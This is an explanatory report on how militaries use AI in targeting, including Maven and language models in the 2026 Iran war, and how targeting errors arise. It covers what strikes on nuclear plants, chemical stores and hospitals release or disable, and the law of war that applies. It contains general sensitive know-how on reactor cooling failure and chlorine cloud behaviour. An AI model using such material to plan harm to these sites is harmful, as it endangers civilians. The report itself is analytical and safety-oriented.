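# AI targeting errors and sensitive sites: nuclear plants, chemical stores, hospitals and the safeguards meant to protect them

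## What does AI do in choosing targets, and where do errors enter?

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, with what, and in what order. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find possible targets in images, rank them and draft plans for hitting them, and some weapons select their own final aim point. A targeting error is a strike on something other than what the attacker believed it was striking, or one with effects the attacker wrongly ruled out.

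Most targeting errors harm the people in or near the place hit. Sensitive sites are facilities, such as nuclear plants, chemical stores and hospitals, where an error can harm many more people by releasing dangerous material or ending a service that people need to stay alive. A protected site is any place that the law of war shields from attack, whether or not it is hazardous. A school is a protected site, and a hospital is both protected and sensitive. The best-documented errors concern schools, homes, cars and an airliner. These cases are good evidence of how attackers hit the wrong target, but they don't show much about what happens when that target holds chlorine or spent nuclear fuel.

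### The life of a target

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. Its targeting cycle has six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, analysts work out which weapons would have the desired effect, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and strike, and analysts assess the result.

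The process for striking a single building typically begins when a satellite image, an intercepted call or an informant suggests that the adversary uses it. An analyst opens a record with the building's location and function. US regional commands keep databases of such records for their part of the world, often long before any war. Another instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *CJCSI 3370.01*, covers target lists in the Modernized Integrated Database and the removal of targets from them. Staff then check whether the intelligence is accurate and current (target vetting) and whether a strike would serve the mission and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (target validation). They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A commander then approves the strike, a unit carries it out, and analysts look at the damage and decide whether to strike again.

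All of that takes time, and the Joint Chiefs call it deliberate targeting. When a target turns up too late to plan for, they use dynamic targeting, which compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists the same six steps in *What is the kill chain* and says speed matters because getting from an observer's sighting to opening fire used to take 15 to 20 minutes by hand, long enough for the enemy to move. Formally, the same standard of intelligence applies to both kinds of targeting, but the Joint Chiefs concede that dynamic targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail" before the strike.

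A warehouse full of chlorine looks like any other warehouse from above, so the missing detail about a sensitive site may be the one that matters. Fixed sites also do not always go through the slower, deliberate targeting process. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. It classes targets as "sensitive" if the likely effects of striking them on civilians, property or the environment are grave enough to pass a national-level notification threshold. The Joint Chiefs name weapons-of-mass-destruction facilities among the targets that need special caution. Both rules work only if somebody has recorded what is inside the site.

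### Three uses of AI

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone footage with computer vision. The present system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and drafts a plan for the strike, including the route and munition. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says such platforms also use AI to estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and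 produce a new target list within minutes. An error in assessing one strike could therefore affect which targets are chosen next.

Since late 2024 Maven has also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It first used Anthropic's Claude and later xAI's Grok. How much these models decide is unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to generate target lists and rank the targets by importance. In a June 2026 court brief, which L'Orient Today covered in *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*, the US government said that Maven, which included Grok, had enabled strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Two international lawyers, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International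 Humanitarian Law* that Grok "generated" those 2,000 targets, which goes further than the filing. As eWeek noted in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, the filing did not describe the model as making battlefield decisions independently. On a cautious reading, language models search and summarise and people choose from the results, though a bad summary can still influence their choice.

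The second use is image recognition, which often feeds a decision-support system and can also be built into a weapon. Ukraine's Avengers software, part of the DELTA combat system, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, and the defence ministry says it identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, which people living near something that resembles a missile launcher would need to judge their risk.

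The third is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Many designs are only partly autonomous, such as a drone whose operator picks the target and whose onboard software then steers the last stretch alone. There is much less public evidence on autonomous weapons in the wars of 2026 than on Maven. Ukraine's ministry says that a human makes the final decision to engage, and the US commander in the Middle East, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said the same of American forces. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, as the law professor Crootof (2026) recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

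Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the line between decision support and autonomy superficial in practice. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf argued that people under time pressure simply approve what the software recommends. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The warning is fair, but the line still matters for the design of safeguards. Decision support allows a person or another program to compare the target with a list of forbidden places before launch. Nobody reviews an autonomous weapon's final aim point, so any protection has to be in place before launch, either in the weapon or in the limits on where and when it may operate.

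### The scale of use in 2026

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* After three weeks, the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including 1,450 in Iran's "industrial base", presumably the category most likely to include stored chemicals. Israel, fighting alongside the United States, had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. Five people familiar with the matter said its military also used Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

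Use of Maven has kept growing since. A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the military to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. All US combatant commands now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). European forces want similar capacity, and one general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026).

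These figures show little beyond pace. "Helped strike" could mean anything from proposing a target to matching it with an aircraft, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former officials, that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites tend to come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Nuclear plants, chemical stores and hospitals are all fixed, so an error there is more likely to come from an old record that AI-assisted planning picks up and uses quickly.

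### Kinds of error

Strikes go wrong in at least five ways:

- Wrong identity. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes took an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people.
- Wrong coordinates. Someone mistypes one digit of a grid reference, and the bomb lands precisely on the building next door.
- Outdated record. In February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, that intelligence maps, by a preliminary US assessment, still did not show as a school.
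- Misjudged side effects. Planners correctly identify an ammunition dump and overlook the ammonia tank beside it.
- Weapon off course. Jamming cuts off a missile's satellite navigation, and it comes down a kilometre short.

(The Vincennes and Minab cases are real; the other three examples are invented.) A check at the approval stage could in principle catch the first four errors, because they exist before launch, but not the fifth, which arises after the commander approves.

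AI can directly cause people to be misidentified. The Associated Press found that Israel's military used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and Khlaaf cites a case in which it confused "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list before somebody caught the mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a subtler case from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected that account. If the survivor was telling the truth, the software still correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

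People also misidentify targets without AI. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. That war was fought largely against people and vehicles, so the share may not hold for industrial plants. Human and machine errors can also combine, as in the Vincennes case. By Crootof's account, the ship's combat system labelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew trusted the label although other data contradicted it.

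Outdated records are the clearest case of AI passing on an error. Software that merges databases takes in their stale entries and displays them in the same way as accurate ones. Woodcock and Dorsey report a former US intelligence analyst's allegation that target records on Iran went years without review, despite a rule requiring a review every three to five years. They argue that AI may not have created such faults, but that it turns them into strikes faster and leaves fewer pauses in which someone might object. For example, if one record in a thousand were dangerously wrong (an invented rate), a force striking 100 targets a day would encounter such a record about every ten days, and a force striking 1,000 a day would encounter one about every day.

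Faster imagery can also help counter stale data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference covered by Defense One that commanders now get new satellite images in minutes instead of hours, with possible targets already marked. Albergotti's sources describe computer vision that compares old and new images pixel by pixel, which could reveal a new wall or a separate entrance, but they say a human reviewer must first notice something odd and ask for the comparison. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites American reporting that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven itself to flag outdated information. It also relays Palantir's position that the company is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

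There is less evidence about the remaining kinds of error, so this part relies more on guesswork. Moving coordinates automatically from image to weapon should prevent typing mistakes, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that a number looked wrong. Software can model a toxic cloud faster than a planner can, but only if the tank is in the record. A weapon that recognises its target by sight might recover after losing satellite navigation, or it might mistake a similar roof for the target.

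Outsiders have difficulty establishing whether AI played any part in a strike. When Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, asked about a student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson answered that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. Only the military holds the records that could confirm or refute this. What counts as an AI error is also disputed. RUSI's commentary and Albergotti's sources treat a strike based on faulty historical data as human error. Woodcock and Dorsey reply that looking for a machine's isolated mistake misses how people, data and software fail as a system. They seem right, at least for anyone designing safeguards, because blaming the person who failed to update one record doesn't stop other records from going out of date.

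### Error and intent

The discussion above covers attackers who would have held fire had they known what they were hitting. A force that intends to destroy a hospital already knows, so exclusion lists, vetting procedures and recognition systems, which work by supplying that information, cannot stop it. More accurate software would only improve its aim. Only law, deterrence and physical defences might prevent such an attack. An attacker can also claim afterwards that a deliberate strike was a mistake, and the physical damage alone will rarely show whether it was.

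Some strikes are neither clearly mistakes nor clearly crimes. A commander may knowingly attack a sensitive site, judging it a lawful target and expecting no release of dangerous material. Any error then lies in the forecast, not in the choice of target. Other strikes result from carelessness so persistent that "mistake" hardly describes them. Woodcock and Dorsey contend that choosing targets from information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. Crootof limits criminal liability to wilful conduct and thinks that standard appropriate, but notes that it allows those accused of recklessness to answer that accidents happen in war, and leaves victims with no assured route to compensation. Safeguards against error can still help in such cases. For example, a logged warning that a record is six years old gives an officer a reason to stop,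 and makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew.

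## What happens when a nuclear plant, chemical store or hospital is hit?

Secondary harm is the death, illness or damage caused by what a strike releases or disables, rather than by the explosion itself. At a nuclear plant it comes from radioactive material escaping from overheated fuel, at a chemical store from poisonous gas or smoke, and at a hospital from patients going without treatment. The size of the bomb is a poor guide to how much secondary harm will follow. Drones and missiles have struck nuclear sites in Ukraine, Iran and the United Arab Emirates since 2022 without any known release that harmed the public. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, although no bomb had hit the plant.

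No public evidence shows that AI chose the target in any of the wartime events described below. AI may have played a part in the 2026 strikes on Iran, since the US military used Maven throughout that campaign. These events are still good evidence of what happens after a hit, because the effects do not depend on who or what picked the aim point.

### Why a reactor that is switched off still needs power

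A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms. Operators can stop that within seconds, but the fragments left behind are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Immediately after shutdown, a core still generates about 7% of its normal power, according to *Nuclear power and war*, a publication of Austria's climate ministry (BMK). Iran's Bushehr reactor produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so it would still produce about 210 megawatts at that point. Heat output drops below 1% of normal power within a day or so, then falls slowly over months and years. Pumps circulate water to carry the heat away. They run on electricity from the grid, or from diesel generators at the plant when the grid fails.

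According to BASE, Germany's nuclear safety office, if a reactor's core cooling fails permanently, the water left in the reactor vessel gradually evaporates and the fuel heats up until it melts. The molten mass may then go through the vessel wall into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the containment cannot withstand this, it fails too and radioactive substances escape. This can happen without a bomb hitting the core. In Scientific American's *Why bombing Iran’s nuclear power plant could cause an environmental disaster*, the nuclear security researcher Ali Alkis calls a loss of cooling over time the most realistic route to a severe accident.

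Spent fuel, which plants keep in pools of water, also needs cooling. If cooling fails, fuel that left the reactor less than a few months earlier can reach about 1,000°C, hot enough for its metal casing to catch fire, and the fire can spread to older fuel nearby (Kang and Lisowski, 2022, *Could an attack on Ukrainian nuclear facilities cause a disaster*).

### Zaporizhzhia, on its last power line

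Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and it stands on the front line. All six reactors have been off since September 2022, according to *War in Ukraine* by Germany's radiation protection office (BfS). The plant generates no electricity, so it needs outside power to run its pumps.

After four years the fuel has cooled a lot. The Dutch nuclear regulator estimates, in ANVS's *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), that an accident would take about three weeks to develop even if the plant lost all power. By then enough pool water would have evaporated to expose the fuel, which could become damaged and release radioactive material, though the regulator expects this to stay in the immediate surroundings. Three weeks is enough time to repair a line, deliver diesel or pump in water. The American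 Nuclear Society, a professional body, argued in 2023 that the fuel, then more than six months out of use, no longer made enough heat to cause a release that could affect the public. The two bodies disagree about whether there could be a release, but on either view it would develop slowly.

Meanwhile the plant keeps losing its outside power supply. The tenth loss began on 23 September 2025, and a week into that outage UN News' *Ukraine* (2025) described it as by far the longest of the war so far. The 15th, on 26 April 2026, lasted about an hour, according to *Update 348* (2026) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. By early July the plant had lost outside power 21 times, according to News On AIR's *IAEA says Ukraine’s Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses off-site power for 21st time* (2026). The 28th loss came on 25 November. That makes ten losses in the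 first three and a half years of the war and 18 in the following 14 months.

In the November outage, the plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. Four diesel generators started automatically. Staff then shut down two to save fuel, turned off the heating and stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the pool pumps at two units running. Coolant temperatures stayed within limits but rose, so staff would have to restart pumps from time to time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The IAEA estimated that the diesel reserve would last more than ten days. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that repair crews reconnected the plant on 5 December, after eleven days, during the ninth local ceasefire the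 IAEA had arranged.

Nobody has established whether the line was cut deliberately. Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026). The same uncertainty surrounds attacks on its staff. Drones killed a plant electrician and a worker from a nearby thermal plant on 9 November 2026; the IAEA named no attacker, and Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom blamed Ukraine (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026).

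A strike far from a nuclear plant can also cut off the power the plant needs. The IAEA's *Update 331*, issued in December 2025, calls the substations that feed Ukraine's nuclear plants "absolutely indispensable" for cooling. Early in 2026, attacks on the grid set off a cascade of disconnections. One reactor shut down automatically, others had to reduce power, and the Chornobyl site lost all outside power, according to the IAEA's *Update 339*. An attacker that stays well away from every nuclear plant could therefore still endanger one by hitting a substation that the attacker's records list as ordinary electrical equipment.

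### How far contamination could reach

Published estimates of the affected area range from one or two square kilometres to parts of five countries, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about the release.

In March 2022, Kang and Lisowski modelled releases at the high end of what a single Zaporizhzhia unit might produce: half of the caesium-137 in its core, or three-quarters of the caesium-137 in its fuel pool. Caesium-137 is a radioactive metal with a half-life of 30 years. The core release would be about twice that of the 1986 Chornobyl accident, and the pool release about seven times. Using weather records from March 2021, they estimated where the caesium would land and counted the people living where it exceeded 1.5 million becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre, roughly the level at which Soviet authorities made relocation compulsory. Depending on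 the accident and the wind, people in up to five countries might have had to move. These estimates no longer apply to Zaporizhzhia, because its cores have been off for four years and its pools no longer hold the freshly removed fuel that could start a fuel-pool fire.

At the low end, Perez, Benhassine and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of a Nuclear Fallout Scenario in the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, found that only the most contaminated one or two square kilometres would need evacuation, but that people up to 50 kilometres away should restrict what they eat and take iodine tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. The team modelled a single scenario and asks for further work that varies the weather and the size of the release. The iodine advice fits a running reactor better than the plant today, because the main radioactive iodine in fuel halves every eight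 days and practically none is left after four years of shutdown.

A strike on a plant that is still operating could do far more harm. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council in June 2025 that a direct hit on Bushehr could cause a very high release of radioactivity, and that cutting its power supply could melt the core. He warned that in the worst case, people from a few to several hundred kilometres away would have to evacuate, shelter or take iodine (*IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, 2025). He gave the same range for the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*. In March 2026 he said that areas "as large or larger than major cities" might have to be evacuated, according to The National's *IAEA warns of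 radiation* (2026).

A nuclear accident may require protective measures several hundred kilometres away, but evacuation is planned only for the area closest to the plant. German plans, revised after the 2011 Fukushima accident, call for evacuation up to 20 kilometres away, sheltering up to 100 kilometres, and iodine tablets for children and pregnant women across the whole country (BfS, 2018). BfS expects that an accident in Ukraine would require, at most, food monitoring and perhaps sales bans in Germany. Air moved from Ukraine to Germany in less than 20% of the cases it analysed over a year.

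Distances are shorter around the Persian Gulf. Spence and Ahmad estimated which cities a spent-fuel fire there could contaminate above the same 1.5 million becquerels. Doha, Dammam, Al-Hofuf and Manama are the most exposed to a fire at Barakah. A fire at Bushehr could affect Shiraz, Ahvaz, Basrah and Kuwait City, at lower probabilities. People in many Gulf states drink desalinated seawater, and Qatar's prime minister has said that his country would run out of water in three days if an accident contaminated the Gulf. That may be too pessimistic. Scientific American points out that reverse osmosis removes caesium from water, and crews used it in the Fukushima clean-up.

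### Strikes on and near nuclear sites

The clearest deliberate attacks are the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. They caused radioactive and chemical contamination inside the Natanz enrichment plant, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi named chemical toxicity as the main concern. Enrichment uses uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive poison. Radioactivity outside the site stayed at normal levels. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025), issued after the fighting, said no rise in off-site radiation had been reported from any of the struck facilities, relying on Iran's own regulator for that assessment. It added that monitors in a 48-nation network would have detected an important release from a damaged power reactor.

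No one struck Bushehr in 2025, although an Israeli military official told the media otherwise before retracting the claim. Strikes came much closer in 2026, and in March a projectile landed 350 metres from the reactor (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). By early April Iranian officials had told the IAEA of a fourth incident (UN News, *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack*, 2026). One of the four killed a security guard and damaged an outbuilding. Satellite images confirmed an impact 75 metres from the perimeter and no damage to the plant (Reuters, *IAEA confirms impact recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant*, 2026).

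The attackers' intended target remains unclear. In a statement carried by Ammon News, Grossi condemned the strikes "regardless of the nature of the intended targets". The strikes may have hit a military target beside the plant as planned, or they may have missed. The American ambassador to the UN had declined on 22 March to promise that the United States would spare Bushehr, so the absence of a direct hit does not prove that a safeguard worked.

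On 17 May 2026 a drone carrying a "significant explosive payload" (IAEA, 2026) damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant, outside the inner perimeter. One reactor relied on emergency diesel generators until enough outside power returned. Radiation stayed normal and nobody was injured. The UAE traced the drone, and others that its defences shot down, to Iraqi territory, but this does not establish whether the people who launched it chose the plant as a target.

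The Chornobyl strike of 14 February 2025 did more lasting damage. A drone hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel shelter over the reactor destroyed in 1986, and started a fire in its cladding. No radiation escaped (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl*). But IAEA inspectors concluded late that year that the shelter could no longer confine radioactive material, although its load-bearing structure was not permanently damaged. The site is therefore less able to withstand another accident or a collapse. Donors pledged €303 million for repairs at a conference in November 2026, according to the EBRD (2026), the development bank that manages the fund. The bank attributes the strike to a Russian drone; Russia denied responsibility, and nobody has publicly proved intent.

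### Chemical stores

Industry stores chlorine and ammonia as liquids, under pressure or at low temperature. When a tank breaks open, some of the liquid turns to gas at once and some sprays out as cold droplets that evaporate more slowly. Chlorine gas is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so the cloud stays near the ground and collects in hollows and basements. Ammonia gas is lighter than air, but a cold release can stay low at first. Wind carries the cloud and thins it. A calm night is the most dangerous time, because the air mixes little and people are asleep downwind.

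A chlorine cloud does most of its damage within minutes or hours, whereas the fuel at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant would take weeks to become dangerous. North America's *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which fire crews use at transport accidents, recommends evacuating everyone within a kilometre of a large chlorine spill from a rail tank car and protecting people for 11 kilometres or more downwind on a still night. In its 2005 planning scenarios, the US Homeland Security Council estimated that an attack on a chlorine tank near a populated area would kill 17,500 people and put 100,000 in hospital.

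Real chlorine releases have usually killed far fewer people. In January 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine in the middle of the night. Nine people died and more than 500 went to hospital, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Graniteville is a small mill town, while the planning scenario is a deliberately severe test for emergency services that puts a city in the path of the cloud. Graniteville is best read as a modest accident and the scenario as close to a worst case, and much of the gap between their death tolls comes from the number of people downwind.

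One of at least two well-known wartime chemical releases happened on 21 March 2022, when ammonia leaked from a tank at the Sumykhimprom plant near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian officials declared a danger zone with a radius of about 2.5 kilometres and reported one injured worker. The wind carried the gas away from Sumy, a city of more than 250,000 people. Ukraine blamed Russian shelling and Russia called the leak a staged provocation, so the public record does not establish whether it was accidental or deliberate, and nothing suggests that AI was involved.

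In October 2016, Islamic State fighters deliberately set fire to a sulphur stockpile at Mishraq, south of Mosul in Iraq, as Iraqi forces advanced. No targeting software was involved. Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency later estimated from satellite measurements that the fire released 161,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in about a week, as much as a small volcanic eruption. According to reports at the time, two civilians died and around a thousand people sought treatment. The toll was much lower than the tonnage alone would suggest, probably because hot smoke rises, sulphur dioxide is less deadly than chlorine, and few people lived close by.

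### Hospitals

People inside a hospital often cannot run or take shelter, and many depend on machines. Some strikes kill dozens at once, as at the Kunduz trauma hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, where 42 people died. Others kill few people immediately but leave the hospital unable to treat patients. When a missile hit Okhmatdyt, Ukraine's largest children's hospital, on 8 July 2024, it killed two adults there, and staff had to move many of the more than 600 child patients elsewhere, including some in intensive care and on dialysis. UN human rights monitors thought a Russian missile had probably hit the hospital directly, while Russia blamed Ukrainian air defence. It is not settled whether the hospital was the intended target, and no public evidence ties AI to the strike.

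Deaths from lost care are harder to count because they happen later and often at home, though occasionally they are recorded. In November 2023 the Gaza health ministry reported that about 40 patients, including premature babies, had died at al-Shifa hospital after its electricity failed. The hospital lacked fuel because of fighting and a siege, so the deaths were not the result of a targeting error or an AI recommendation. They still show how quickly patients die when a hospital loses power for any reason.

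Peacetime research gives a better measure of the slower losses. Gujral and Basu studied hospital closures in California and found that rural closures raised deaths among the area's inpatients by 5.9%, while urban closures had no measurable effect because patients had other hospitals to go to. Wartime losses should usually be worse, because nobody plans the closure, roads may be impassable and the remaining hospitals are already full of wounded people. Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that halving access to health care during the West African Ebola outbreak led to about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, compared with about 11,300 deaths from Ebola itself. Their figure comes from a model of whole countries, so it cannot simply be applied to a single hospital, but it suggests that losing access to care can kill about as many people as the emergency that disrupted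 it.

Deaths from lost care can overtake the deaths on site. In an invented example, a strike kills 20 people in a hospital whose emergency surgery saves ten lives a week. Other hospitals can take half of those surgical patients, so five people a week die for lack of an operation. After four weeks, as many people have died from lost care as from the explosion. A field hospital that opens after a week would prevent most of those later deaths, so the total also depends on what happens after the strike.

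### Why similar strikes end so differently

A facility's label is a poor guide to how much dangerous material it holds. On 27 March 2026 attackers severely damaged Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab and, by Iranian accounts, hit a uranium processing plant at Ardakan, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*. Khondab held no declared nuclear material, and Ardakan makes yellowcake, a uranium powder that is only weakly radioactive because it has never been in a reactor. Neither site could produce anything like the reactor accident that could follow a strike on the Bushehr nuclear power plant. A military database might still list all three under the same heading.

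Dangerous material also has to escape and reach people. Reactor fuel sits behind several barriers, and heat normally has to break these down over hours or longer before a release occurs. That gives staff time to intervene if they have power, water and safe access. A tank of liquefied gas has a single wall, and the gas inside is already under pressure that will force it out through a hole. One accidental hit therefore seems more likely to cause a catastrophe at a chemical store than at a reactor that has been off for years, even though the reactor attracts far more attention.

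Many of the conditions that determine a strike's effects change faster than target records do. In 2022, a complete loss of cooling at Zaporizhzhia could have threatened a running core within hours. The plant still has six reactors at the same location, but a core would now be threatened only after about three weeks without cooling. A chlorine tank can go from full to empty within days, and the wind can turn in an hour. A hospital becomes much more important when a neighbouring one closes. A target record that correctly gives a site's name, location and function can therefore still badly mislead a planner about what a strike would do.

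## What does the law require before a strike near such a site?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has special rules for nuclear power stations and hospitals but none for chemical plants. The main hospital rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state. Most of the others are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues that the protocol's basic rules on sparing civilians still bind these three states as custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law.

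### Nuclear power stations

Article 56 of the Protocol covers "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". It bans attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release dangerous forces (floodwater or radioactivity) and so cause severe losses among civilians. The ban extends to other military objectives at or near the site if hitting them could have the same result. For an ordinary target, a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain, but under Article 56 an attack that may cause severe losses in this way is unlawful regardless of the gain.

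A nuclear power station loses its special protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. For a dam or dyke to lose protection, it must also be in use for something other than its normal function. A military objective near the plant, such as an artillery position, loses protection only if it gives the same kind of support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it. Even when special protection is lost, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release.

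Zaporizhzhia generates no electricity, so the exception for power supply cannot apply to it. But the long shutdown may also weaken its protection, because Article 56 applies only where an attack may cause severe civilian losses, and the Dutch nuclear regulator expects any release from the plant to stay in the immediate surroundings. A lawyer could therefore argue that the special ban no longer covers the plant, leaving only the general rules on civilian objects. Whether the ban still applies would depend on how far the fuel has cooled.

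The only nuclear sites Article 56 covers are those that generate electricity, so it also leaves out enrichment plants such as Natanz, research reactors and separate stores of spent fuel. A substation 100 kilometres from a reactor is hardly "in the vicinity", so it is probably not covered either, even if the reactor's cooling pumps depend on it.

None of the three main parties to the 2026 Iran war was bound by Article 56 as a treaty rule. The United States has long held that Article 56 is not customary law where it goes beyond the ordinary rules. Britain and France joined the Protocol but declared that they could not guarantee such installations absolute protection. A weaker customary rule requires particular care in any attack on these installations. States can also agree to further protection, as India and Pakistan have done for their nuclear installations.

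### Chemical plants

Article 56 covers only the three kinds of installation it lists after the word "namely", and a chlorine store or an ammonia tank is not among them. General rules apply instead. A chemical plant is a civilian object unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A plant that only makes fertiliser for farms would normally be a civilian object, but one that supplies an explosives factory might not be.

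If the plant is a military objective, the rule of proportionality prohibits a strike when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Deaths from a gas cloud count as much as deaths from the blast. But if the military gain is large enough, a commander may breach a chlorine tank even when this would kill several hundred people, whereas Article 56 prohibits breaching a dam that might drown as many, unless an exception applies.

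When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, such as a depot in open country rather than one beside an ammonia tank. Article 54 forbids attacking drinking water installations to deprive civilians of water, which would protect a waterworks and the chlorine it keeps for treatment. The Protocol's ban on environmental damage offers less protection because it covers only damage that is widespread, long-term and severe, and a chlorine cloud disperses within hours.

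### Hospitals

Under Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack". Under Article 19, a hospital can lose this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from the roof. The attacker must then give a warning, with a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases", and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, and neither is keeping small arms taken from them. After protection ends, the rules on proportionality and precautions still cover the patients.

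The warning gives staff time to move patients or to tell the attacker that it is wrong about the building. But it only helps if the attacker knows the building is a hospital. A planner whose database lists it as a barracks has no reason to send a warning. An autonomous weapon that detects gunfire from a hospital and responds at once also skips the warning, so in practice a person has to decide that a hospital has lost its protection.

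### The duty to verify

All these rules depend on the attacker knowing what the target is. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites a UN war crimes tribunal's report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. More is feasible for senior officers than for junior ones, since a headquarters can order a review of ten-year-old records and a pilot cannot. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary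 School a War Crime?*, quotes commentators who think the duty to gather information in advance can reach the highest levels of command. Boothby points out that the Minab strike came on the first day of the war, after a long build-up that gave planners every opportunity to check.

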